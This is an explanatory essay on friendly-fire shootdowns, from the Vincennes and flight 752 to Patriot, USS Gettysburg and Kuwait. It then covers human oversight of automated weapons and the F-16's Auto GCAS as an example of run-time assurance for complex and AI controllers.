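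The crew kept the F-14 label even though the code never reappeared. Crowe argued that the label made little difference, because an unidentified aircraft flying at the ship would have looked just as threatening. But it did lead the crew to tell the task force commander that an F-14 was approaching, and to address their later military warnings to an Iranian fighter.

The change of track number created another possible source of error. The Vincennes first labelled the airliner 4474, then adopted 4131, the number the Sides was using. About three minutes later, a British ship's data link assigned 4474 to a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone who entered the old number would now see the wrong aircraft, and one operator on the Vincennes called up that track for five seconds. The aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the airliner's speed as 445 and 450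 knots, although Aegis had recorded about 380.

Fogarty ruled out a fault in which the data link gave two aircraft the same track number at the same time. Someone could still have looked up the wrong track, but the distant aircraft was above 11,000 feet, so reading its altitude would not explain the reports of 7,800 feet.

### Warnings without an answer

The American ships sent nine warnings. Five were on the military distress frequency, where the Navy's briefing told crews that commercial aircraft would not answer. The other four were on the civil distress frequency, but mostly identified the aircraft by course, speed and position, so a pilot had to work out that the message was meant for him. ICAO found that only one was specific to flight 655. This was apparently the last, which the Sides sent with a transponder code less than a minute before Rogers turned the key.

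Nobody knows whether the pilots heard any of the warnings. Crowe called it negligent not to monitor the civil distress frequency. The ICAO inquiry, reproduced in *Excerpts From Report of Icao Fact-Finding Investigation* (1989), found that the crew were properly certified and saw no sign that they were unfit to fly. The pilots were talking to air traffic control, but the Vincennes could not listen in because American ships in the Gulf had only one radio for the civil band. It was tuned to the distress frequency, and changing its preset channels could take more than an hour.

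Even a warning that a pilot heard and obeyed could be dangerous. Less than a month earlier, a British Airways pilot had followed another American warship's instruction to turn and nearly collided with a second airliner.

An officer on the Vincennes stood up and called out that the target might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. On the Sides, two sailors concluded that it was a commercial flight and said they had told the officer in charge, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of the Sides had also judged that the aircraft was not a threat. None of these assessments reached the task force commander. He approved the engagement using information from the Vincennes that he had no time to verify, so his approval added a second person to the decision but no independent check.

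### Forty-three seconds near Tehran

The crew that shot down flight 752 operated a Tor, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radar and short-range missiles. At about 02:00 on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani five days earlier. Iran expected a counterattack, and air defence crews around Tehran were on their highest alert. A Guard commander later said they had received several warnings of incoming cruise missiles.

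Iran's investigators say the Tor moved 100 metres at 04:54 and that its direction reading was then off by 105 degrees. An aircraft climbing away from Tehran's airport, to the southeast, would therefore have seemed to approach from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. The Iranian military had cleared the flight in advance, as WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020) recounts, so some part of the air defence organisation knew that an airliner was about to leave.

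*The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (Government of Canada, 2021), by a forensic team with access to classified intelligence, uses Iran's timings to set out the flight's last minutes. The airliner took off at 06:12. At 06:13:56 the air defence operator classified it as a threat, apparently taking it for a cruise missile. At 06:14:19 he tried to report it to his coordination centre, but the message did not get through. He waited 20 seconds and fired without approval. The first missile exploded near the aircraft at 06:14:56, and he fired a second 13 seconds later. The pilots tried to regain control, but the aircraft crashed at 06:18.

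Iran issued its final report in March 2021. Iranian and Canadian investigators disagree about much of the shootdown, but both accept that the operator probably mistook the airliner for a hostile target. The Canadians found no evidence of premeditation and nothing to contradict Iran's statement that he fired without permission.

| Subject | Iran's final report | Government of Canada |
|---|---|---|
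| Misalignment | It arose during the 100-metre move | So short a move should not normally cause it, and commanders should have noticed |
| State of the Tor | On standby until 06:07 | Probably operating for about six hours |
| Failed message | The operator sent it, but the centre never received it | Nobody has shown that he sent it; if the link failed, overload is likelier than jamming |
| Cause | A chain of errors by the operator | Also failures of command, planning and airspace management |
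| Risk to flights leaving Tehran | Low, with military clearance as a safeguard | Badly underestimated |
| Second missile | Probably did not affect the aircraft | Appears to have exploded; its effect is unknown |

Neither investigation is complete. Iran had the crash site, the witnesses and the military's records, but its aviation investigators treated military decisions as outside their scope. Canada examined those decisions without access to the people who made them. Four other flights left the airport between 05:00 and 05:39, and FlightGlobal says it is unclear why the crew targeted the fifth. If the Tor was on standby, as Iran says, it posed no risk to the earlier flights. The Canadians doubt that anyone would leave a launcher idle during such an alert. They infer that the operator had probably asked about the earlier flights and that his superiors missed the chance to notice the misalignment,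 but they have no record of those conversations.

The evidence against Iran's airspace decision is much stronger. American regulators barred their own airlines from Iranian airspace at 03:40, but their notice did not go to the Ukrainian airline. Iran cleared traffic from four air routes near the Iraqi border from about 05:15 but left Tehran's airspace open without warning airlines. It issued its first formal notices three hours after the crash. For flight 752, the Iranian military's only safeguard was to require its own clearance before departure, which was of no use unless somebody told the launcher's crew about the flight.

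### A fax through the Swiss embassy

While the Tor crew could not reach a command centre in their own country, the American and Iranian governments were exchanging messages through Switzerland, which represents American interests in Tehran. The Times of Israel's *Swiss back channel helped defuse US-Iran tensions after Soleimani strike*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that hours after the killing of Soleimani, Washington sent an encrypted fax to a sealed room in the Swiss embassy, warning Iran not to escalate. The Swiss ambassador hand-delivered it to the Iranian foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, who responded by calling the American secretary of state a bully. More messages followed, and officials in both countries described them as far more measured than the public threats, according to Dawn.

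After its missile attack, Iran sent word through the Swiss that its retaliation would end there, according to *US and Iran Reverse Crisis Through Secret Messages via Swiss Embassy* (The Asia Business Daily, citing the New York Times). President Trump then chose new sanctions over a military response. A senior American official told reporters that the Swiss had played a critical role in avoiding miscalculation (The Washington Times, 2020).

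The use of the channel is well documented, but the evidence for its effect is mainly the judgement of officials, many of them anonymous. The missile attack had killed no Americans, which also made it easier for Trump to stop. A former Swiss ambassador credits the channel with containing the crisis, but writes in Fortune (2026) that he can "only assume" what passed through it. After the crisis, the International Crisis Group argued for a US-Iran hotline and still described the two countries as having no effective channel of communication.

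The Swiss link could carry assurances between governments in a dispute that lasted for days. But it relied on a fax and a walk across the city, which was too slow to help identify an aircraft in 43 seconds. Iran's message also left open whether the Americans would strike back, which its own air defence crews most needed to know. Four hours after Iran's attack, the crews were still expecting cruise missiles.

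Both governments also first gave false explanations. Crowe said that flight 655 was diving and outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Iranian officials blamed a technical fault for flight 752 and denied for three days that a missile had hit it. In either case, an adversary would have had good reason to doubt a message about the accident.

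### Designing for the next mistake

After visiting a mock-up of the Aegis control room, Crowe recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. An arrow or a short altitude history would have let everyone around the captain see that the airliner was climbing without having to calculate it. Such a display corrects a false report but doesn't show intent, since an attacker can climb too. Misidentification has also continued despite decades of experience with Aegis. Another cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American fighter in 2024.

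Crews also need civil flight data on the same screen as the radar picture. The Vincennes crew had a printed schedule, which was a poor guide to a flight running 27 minutes late, and the Tor crew may have had no flight data at all. A live feed could also have exposed the Tor unit's misalignment, because every airliner would have appeared in one place on the feed and another on the radar. But crews could not treat the feed as proof that an aircraft was civilian, because Iranian military aircraft in 1988 sometimes used civil codes and followed commercial routes, and an attacker could do the same.

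The third change is to hold fire by default when the commander cannot be reached. Iran says its rules already required this, but the operator could launch anyway, so the rule depended on him obeying it while frightened. A technical lock that needed a code from the command centre would have stopped him. The lock would not have saved flight 655, because Rogers reached his commander and got permission.

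Locking a launcher when it loses radio contact is dangerous if the threat is real. The Tor can hit targets at 12 to 16 kilometres, and a cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 12 kilometres in 48 seconds. A crew that spends a minute trying to restore a radio link may lose its only chance to fire. Air defences are also among the first things an attacker tries to destroy, and if every launcher locked when it lost contact, the attacker could disable them all by jamming their radios.

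A simple calculation shows when the price is worth paying. Let *p* be the chance that the target is a real missile, *M* the number of people it would kill if it got through, and *A* the number aboard an airliner. If a shot always destroys its target, holding fire costs fewer lives on average when:

*p < A ÷ (A + M)*

With 176 people on the airliner and 20 at risk from a missile, the crew should hold fire unless it is about 90% sure that the target is a missile. If the missile would kill 1,000 people, the threshold falls to 15%. A launcher guarding a crowded base might therefore need a different default from one guarding an empty runway.

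The value of *p* depends partly on what other aircraft are nearby. Near a busy airport, most radar contacts are airliners, so a crew that cannot reach its commander should be very reluctant to fire. Closing the airspace removes most of those airliners, which protects passengers and leaves the crew freer to defend itself. Iran kept the airport open while its launchers were on alert. This made a mistaken shot more likely and left a hold-fire rule as the passengers' last protection, despite the risks such a rule poses to the defenders.

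## Patriot missiles and later shootdowns of friendly aircraft

The crews of the Vincennes and the Tor each chose to fire. A Patriot battery, the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles, can fire without anyone choosing to if its crew has set it to automatic. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. Automation contributed to both losses. There is much less evidence that it contributed when an American cruiser later shot down an American fighter, or when a Kuwaiti pilot apparently shot down three American fighters.

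### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station for the crew. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and an Air Force authority gives permission to fire. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the steps of an engagement. The radar detects an object, and the computer classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar transmissions). The crew adds what it knows from other sources, and either the crew or the computer decides whether to fire. The crew can still abort the missile in flight.

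In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve every shot, which keeps a human "in the loop". The battery fires in automatic mode unless an operator stops it, so the human is only "on the loop".

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, mostly for the US Army. A contractor's engineer told him that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and a country under nuclear attack would tolerate some mistaken shots. Patriot works lower down, in more crowded skies, where a computer can more easily confuse objects. Hawley calls its software "brittle", meaning it works poorly in unusual or ambiguous situations. The automatic mode is also nearly all-or-nothing, so operators have few opportunities to influence an engagement.

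When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews did use it in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi Scud missiles left too little time for people to control every step. Some crews reported near misses with friendly aircraft, but none fired on one, and the Army came away with great faith in the system. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of relying on such automation and urged the Army to be cautious, but he failed to persuade it.

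### A Tornado classified as a missile

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A nearby Patriot crew, watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

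The Patriot crew followed rules that let them fire in self-defence. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British Board of Inquiry's findings on why nothing else prevented the shot.

| Safeguard | How it failed |
|---|---|
| Classification software | Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado |
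| Encrypted IFF (Mode 4) | The Tornado did not reply, most likely because of a power failure in its IFF equipment |
| Unencrypted IFF (Mode 1) | The battery had no codes loaded |
| Shared picture of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
| Flight routes | Planners had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries |
| Crew judgement | Crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system |

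When IFF fails, a friendly aircraft can look hostile. Patriot's software treated the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile. The Tornado's crew did not know about the IFF fault, because some power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning, so they had no reason to use their procedures for flying without it. Ground crew had tested the equipment before the engines started, but investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's warning cover every kind of failure.

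The missing Mode 1 codes may have mattered less than they appear to in the table. If the power failure disabled the whole transponder, it could not have replied in either mode. The missing communications equipment probably mattered more. Without it, the battery could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery, and the inquiry thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF.

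Waiting would also have helped, because the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the crew could not know that, and if the target had been a missile, waiting might have killed them.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's inquiry attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder and found no negligence. This doesn't contradict the British inquiry, since a working transponder would have prevented the shot. But transponders will sometimes fail, and the longer British list shows how many other safeguards needed repair.

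### An order that fired a missile

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check on each target without giving up the automatic mode, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The computer could still select a target, but no missile would fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Then electromagnetic interference created a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare the launchers, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor turned on its seeker to look for the nonexistent missile, but found the F/A-18 and destroyed it.

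The standby rule put a person in the loop, but the effect of the command to bring a launcher to ready depended on the mode. The command only prepared the launcher in semi-automatic mode, whereas in automatic mode, with a target already selected, it gave permission to fire. The tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. A separate command to fire would have removed the ambiguity.

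An Army board recommended reprimanding him because it thought he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and thinks the reprimand was unwarranted, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Being able to abort gives crews a few more seconds to judge, but it helps only if someone has begun to doubt the target.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

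Patriot did well against its intended targets. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. They stopped eight and probably the ninth. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

The Patriots wrongly engaged two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, an error rate of about one in 20,000. Even at this low rate, two of the eleven targets they engaged, or 18%, were friendly, because friendly sorties far outnumbered enemy missiles. The same base-rate effect makes most missile warnings false. At one error per 1,000 sorties, the batteries would have engaged 41 friendly aircraft and nine missiles.

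Counting sorties also understates the opportunities for error, because each flight could pass several of the roughly 60 batteries in the field. The Defense Science Board put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. With that many observations, even a very unlikely failure could be expected to happen sometime during the war.

Errors this rare are hard to find in advance. If one flight in 20,000 leads to a wrong engagement, a trial with 1,000 friendly flights has about a 95% chance of producing no wrong engagements. A trial would need about 60,000 flights for a 95% chance of producing at least one. It would also have to reproduce the conditions that cause the error, such as a battery without its communications equipment.

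The ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles also changes from war to war. In a conflict with 1,000 of each, the same error rate would probably lead to no shootdowns of friendly aircraft. The Board accepted that Patriot would need to operate largely automatically against heavy missile attacks, but found this poorly suited to Iraq, where there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

The Board also found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very badly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had resolved to fix it. Officials tended to assume that Patriot batteries, radar planes and Aegis ships routinely shared what they detected, but the necessary links did not exist, and a battery could be "very much alone". One result was a third friendly-fire incident, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site. The Board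 warned, however, that investigators often had too little data to establish exact causes.

### Trained to trust the system

In 2004 Army Major General Michael Vane asked Hawley's laboratory to find out what had gone wrong. He wanted to know how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley concluded that the Army had trusted the system naively and had not prepared its crews to oversee it. After the 1991 war, the Army had reduced its crews' training and experience level. Training was mostly rote drills, so crews could complete the standard procedure but had little practice deciding when the computer was wrong.

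He also argues that supervising automation is hard for anyone. People are prone to automation bias and cannot stay alert for long when nothing happens. Because they no longer control the engagement, they lose track of what the system is doing, and when something looks odd they must work out the situation before they can correct it. Their skills also fade. A poorly trained crew therefore leaves the Army with what he calls "a de facto fully automated system", even though an operator can legally stop it. American policy has long required "positive human control" of such weapons, but in his experience officials were satisfied if somebody was sitting at the console.

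Hawley had predicted trouble in 1992, so he had some reason to see the 2003 shootdowns as proof that he was right. His evidence is also a personal account, not a controlled experiment. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board both found that crews had learned to trust the system, and a senior specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the 1992 paper had predicted everything.

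It is less certain that better training would have saved either aircraft. The British inquiry described the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, although their training had focused on generic threats and neglected false alarms. Hawley says he is no longer sure what training would be adequate for this kind of supervision.

The Army added more oversight of decisions to fire, and it taught crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications. But it did not substantially lengthen the training, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. As of 2017, similar errors were still occurring in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

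Patriot's design shares the blame with crew training. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot losses and the Vincennes shootdown to argue that flaws in how the military buys and develops software contribute to accidents. Hawley similarly criticizes the Pentagon for fixing detailed requirements at the start and then moving in one direction through development, testing and use. Crews had little influence over a mode that the Army included in Patriot partly because Safeguard already had it.

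### How much human control is possible?

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. The Air Force had already gone further after the loss of the F/A-18, barring Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for batteries to get permission, so the order effectively removed Patriot from combat. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the restriction did not harm the coalition.

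In an example with invented numbers, a battery detects a ballistic missile 90 seconds before impact. The computer needs 10 seconds to calculate the missile's path, and an interceptor must launch 40 seconds before impact to hit it at a useful height. The operator therefore has 90 − 10 − 40 = 40 seconds to decide. That may be enough to check one track, but a call to a distant headquarters could use all of it. If eight missiles arrive together, the operator has five seconds for each.

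A rule that let the computer engage missiles but required a person to approve shots at aircraft would not have saved either aircraft in 2003, because the computer had classified both as missiles. Such a rule does not require human approval when the computer mistakes an aircraft for a missile.

How much people can check during an engagement still depends on the type of missile. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, which could have been enough for a useful check if they had been connected to the wider air defence network. For ballistic missiles, especially many at once, people have to make most of the important choices beforehand. They can limit the software's targets to missiles the enemy owns, as the British inquiry wanted, give returning aircraft safe corridors, as the Defense Science Board proposed, and reserve the automatic mode for times and places where they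 expect a missile attack.

Requiring a second radar to confirm the track might have saved the F/A-18, if the same interference did not affect both radars. Each of these measures has a drawback. Narrow criteria may miss a missile that nobody knew the enemy had, an enemy may learn the corridors, and waiting for a second radar uses up some of the 40 seconds. But all of them let people use their judgement when they have hours to think.

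### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Human approval can fail to prevent friendly fire even when a weapon system is not in automatic mode. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, part of the group escorting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, fired at two of the carrier's F/A-18s. The group had arrived about a week earlier and had just carried out its first strike on the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen. Business Insider, which reviewed the Navy's investigation, reports that the crew mistook both jets for Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles. Nobody died, but one missile destroyed a jet that was preparing to land and another narrowly missed the second jet. The ship also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

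The Navy released its findings on 4 December 2025. Investigators judged the captain's decision to fire neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given the information he had, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy blamed too little joint training between the cruiser and the carrier group, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means speaking up firmly when a colleague, including a superior, is about to make a mistake.

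None of those causes is a fault in automation, although equipment did play a part. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment behind the errors of that night. The Navy also had a code word, "Bittersweet", for warning of possible friendly fire, but commanders saw the danger too late to use it.

The comparison with the 2003 shootdowns weakens any simple argument for human control. The Patriot crews had too little information and had learned to defer to a computer, whereas the Gettysburg's captain had the authority to decide and, in the investigators' view, enough information to make a better decision. Giving people more authority would not have helped him, but better practice with the carrier's aircraft, working equipment and a crew more willing to challenge him might have.

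### Kuwait, March 2026

At about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command said that day, in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), that Kuwaiti air defences had shot down the fighters by mistake during Iranian attacks with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones.

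Reports soon pointed to a fighter rather than the ground-launched missiles that the phrase "air defences" had suggested. Ukrainska Pravda's *Kuwaiti pilot accidentally downs three US F-15s over Kuwait* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal story based on three people familiar with early reports. One of them, an American official, said a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had launched three missiles at the American jets. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, people familiar with the matter also suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 and said ground fire was no longer the leading theory.

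The visible damage fits this account. Video appears to show one F-15E spiralling down with its tail on fire and both vertical stabilisers missing. A former Air Force fighter pilot told the magazine that the survival of all six crew members suggested a shot from behind, probably by a heat-seeking missile with a fairly small warhead. This inference is reasonable, but it does not identify the pilot or show that one aircraft fired every missile. Janes called the claim that a single Kuwaiti fighter was responsible uncorroborated, and the two reports may rely on some of the same anonymous sources.

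It is still unknown why the pilot might have fired. Kuwaiti forces were on edge because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before. A pilot would normally query an unknown aircraft by IFF and, if the query gets no friendly reply, try to identify the aircraft by eye. Early reports did not establish whether the F-15Es had their IFF on. Iranian pilots have claimed that their low-level raid confused the Kuwaitis into firing, but they have an interest in taking credit.

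The US military does not appear to have published a conclusion. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) stated in late September that public information had still not fully explained the misidentification. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three jets as destroyed by friendly fire over Kuwait but does not identify the shooter or the cause.

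Some commentators nevertheless linked the incident to AI, including New Lines in *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, published while the investigation was still pending. If the reports about the F/A-18 are right, a pilot fired at the F-15Es. Faulty radar data or a mistaken instruction from the ground could have misled the pilot, but no public evidence shows that either did, or that AI was involved.

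Another American fighter went down on 4 December 2026, near the Strait of Hormuz. Central Command's preliminary assessment is that the F-16's pilot ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", after Iranian forces launched drones and missiles towards ships and American forces in the area. As in Kuwait, the mistake came during real attacks, when crews have more reason to expect an enemy but many friendly aircraft are also in the air. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*, reports that it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16 directly.

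## Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter jets

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control when the jet is about to hit the ground, flies it clear and returns control to the pilot. This reverses the roles in the Patriot system, where the US Army expected crews to correct the computer's mistakes. The US Air Force credits Auto GCAS with saving a dozen pilots since 2014.

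Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they pass out in a hard turn, lose track of which way is up, or notice the danger too late. These accidents account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) from DVIDS, the US military's media service. Earlier safety systems only warned the pilot. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) points out that such systems are prone to false alarms and cannot help a pilot who is unable to respond.

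### The last safe moment

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic voice told him to pull up, and his instructor radioed him to recover. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) recount in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the jet's automatic ground-collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) took over as the instructor shouted for the third time. It recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

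Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the jet would follow if a recovery began immediately, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. While the path stays clear, the pilot keeps control, even in a steep dive towards a mountain. When the path touches the buffer, the system rolls the jet upright and pulls up at 5 g. Once the jet's course clears the ground, the pilot gets control back.

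The F-16 version always uses this manoeuvre. Engineers can verify a fixed manoeuvre in advance, and pilots trust it because they learn to fly the same one, although a computer could calculate a better escape for each situation. In a 2010 flight-test project, engineers and pilots carried out more than 2,000 automatic recoveries, according to Edwards Air Force Base, the Air Force's test centre in California.

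A rough calculation shows how much height a recovery needs. Take a jet diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second (about 490 knots), with its wings already level. About 1 g of the 5 g pull only offsets gravity, so about 4 g bends the flight path into an arc:

*radius = speed² ÷ acceleration = 250² ÷ (4 × 9.8) ≈ 1,590 metres*

*height lost = radius × (1 − cos 45°) ≈ 1,590 × 0.293 ≈ 470 metres*

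The pull-up lasts about five seconds. Each second of delay before it begins adds about 180 metres (250 × sin 45°) to the altitude lost. If rolling upright takes one second, the whole recovery needs about 650 metres. A pilot who took two seconds to react to a warning would need another 360 metres.

The 4 g figure is slightly pessimistic, because less of gravity works against the pull in a steep dive. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses an equation that accounts for this and gives an altitude loss of about 450 metres for the same dive. Speed matters much more. At 350 metres per second, the simple formula gives a loss of more than 900 metres.

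### Why preventing collisions comes last

The designers ranked their requirements, and preventing collisions came third.

| Requirement, in order | Main design rules | Cost in protection |
|---|---|---|
| Do no harm | No recovery during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, with the nose too high relative to the airflow, or after a supporting system fails; the pilot can interrupt | None in those conditions |
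| Do not interfere | No recovery during landing; otherwise wait until the last moment; the pilot can choose a thinner buffer or switch the system off | Less room for error, or no protection at all |
| Prevent collisions | Roll upright and pull up when the predicted path reaches the buffer | |

"Do no harm" comes first because a false activation could kill the pilot. For example, if the navigation equipment gave the wrong attitude, Auto GCAS might roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks the equipment it depends on and stays inactive if something has failed. This fail-safe design works because the pilot can normally still fly the jet.

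To learn what pilots would regard as interference, researchers in a 1995 study had them dive at the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured how much time was left at that point before the last moment when pulling up would still clear the ground. They set the limit at 1.5 seconds and counted any automatic recovery that began with less time left as free of nuisance.

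In the worked example, the jet loses about 270 metres of height in 1.5 seconds. The system should therefore take over between 920 and 650 metres above the ground. That range has to allow for any errors in the map, the jet's position and the predicted path.

The order of the requirements makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to do so. A hypothetical version that prevents 98% of collisions when it is on, but irritates half the pilots into disabling it, would prevent 49% of collisions across the fleet, fewer than a version that prevents 90% and stays on in every jet.

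Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms contributed most to their trust in the system. The pilots also valued its reliability, the familiar recovery manoeuvre, and two arrows on the cockpit display that move together as it approaches. The sample was small, and test pilots know the system far better than most pilots do. Mark Skoog, who co-wrote the study, had also co-written the designers' paper on Auto GCAS.

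The same study warned that pilots could trust the system too much. A pilot who believes that it will always step in may fly more aggressively, and the arrows could help a pilot judge how close to the ground to go. Flying this way would use up the safety margin that Auto GCAS adds. False activations also remain a concern. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) proposes new ways to avoid early recoveries that disrupt pilots and weaken their trust.

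A pilot using Auto GCAS is "on the loop", like a Patriot crew operating in automatic mode. But an unnecessary pull-up usually only interrupts a manoeuvre, whereas an unnecessary missile launch can kill a friendly aircrew.

### Pilots and aircraft saved

The Air Force's highest count is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. It comes from *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system. Earlier counts were lower, with seven aircraft and eight pilots by 2019. Each count includes one more pilot than aircraft, presumably because one of the jets had two people aboard.

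Calling an event a "save" means judging what would otherwise have happened. The 2016 case is convincing because the pilot was unconscious. Some of the other pilots might have recovered on their own, but the nuisance rule makes this less likely, because the system waits until after an alert pilot would have pulled up.

AFRL also says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these accidents. According to Lyons and colleagues, that figure was the designers' goal for the share of past accidents the system would have prevented, so it isn't a success rate measured in service. Measuring a success rate would require counting the jets that hit the ground with the system installed, and the published tallies of saves don't include them.

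No system can recover a jet that no longer has room to manoeuvre. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design, Integration, & Flight Test* (Swihart, Barfield and colleagues, 2011) counts flying into a closed canyon as a ground collision when nothing the pilot does afterwards can prevent the crash. Auto GCAS also cannot help a pilot who has switched it off. Air Force Reserve Command reports that testers work on fixes for problems found in the field, and on digital cards that let older F-16s with analogue flight controls run the system.

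The F-35 received Auto GCAS in 2019, and its programme office expects the system to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the fleet's lifetime, according to *Auto GCAS* by Lockheed Martin, the jet's manufacturer. The F-16 system remains in use, and Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* shows technicians servicing it in March 2026. Israel's defence ministry has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars for a similar system on its F-16s, according to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*.

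### The same method for other controllers

Auto GCAS is an example of run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor keeps a complex controller within safety limits. Hobbs and colleagues describe a general design in which the primary controller may be a person, a neural network or any software too complex to verify fully, and the monitor can switch control to a separate backup.

The monitor has to act before the limit is broken. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. A useful monitor therefore checks whether the backup can still keep the machine within the limit. For a diving jet, the condition is:

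*height above the ground − height a recovery would lose ≥ 0*

Auto GCAS tests this by simulating the recovery in flight. Simpler machines can use a boundary that engineers have calculated in advance.

Run-time assurance is attractive for AI because engineers can concentrate their proof on the monitor and the backup. The primary controller can grow more complex, or change every week, without making that proof harder or requiring engineers to repeat it. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls run-time assurance the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until engineers can prove the properties of neural networks directly. Auto GCAS itself contains no machine learning.

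Run-time assurance also adds components that can fail or be hacked. Hobbs and colleagues advise against it where a simple controller would do the job. They note that the proof relies on a mathematical model of the machine, so it no longer holds if the real machine behaves too differently from the model.

### AI pilots in the X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 that the Air Force modified so experimental software can fly it. In December 2022, AI agents flew it in 12 tests against simulated opponents, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. DARPA (2023), a Pentagon research agency, reported no major problems but some differences between the flights and the simulations.

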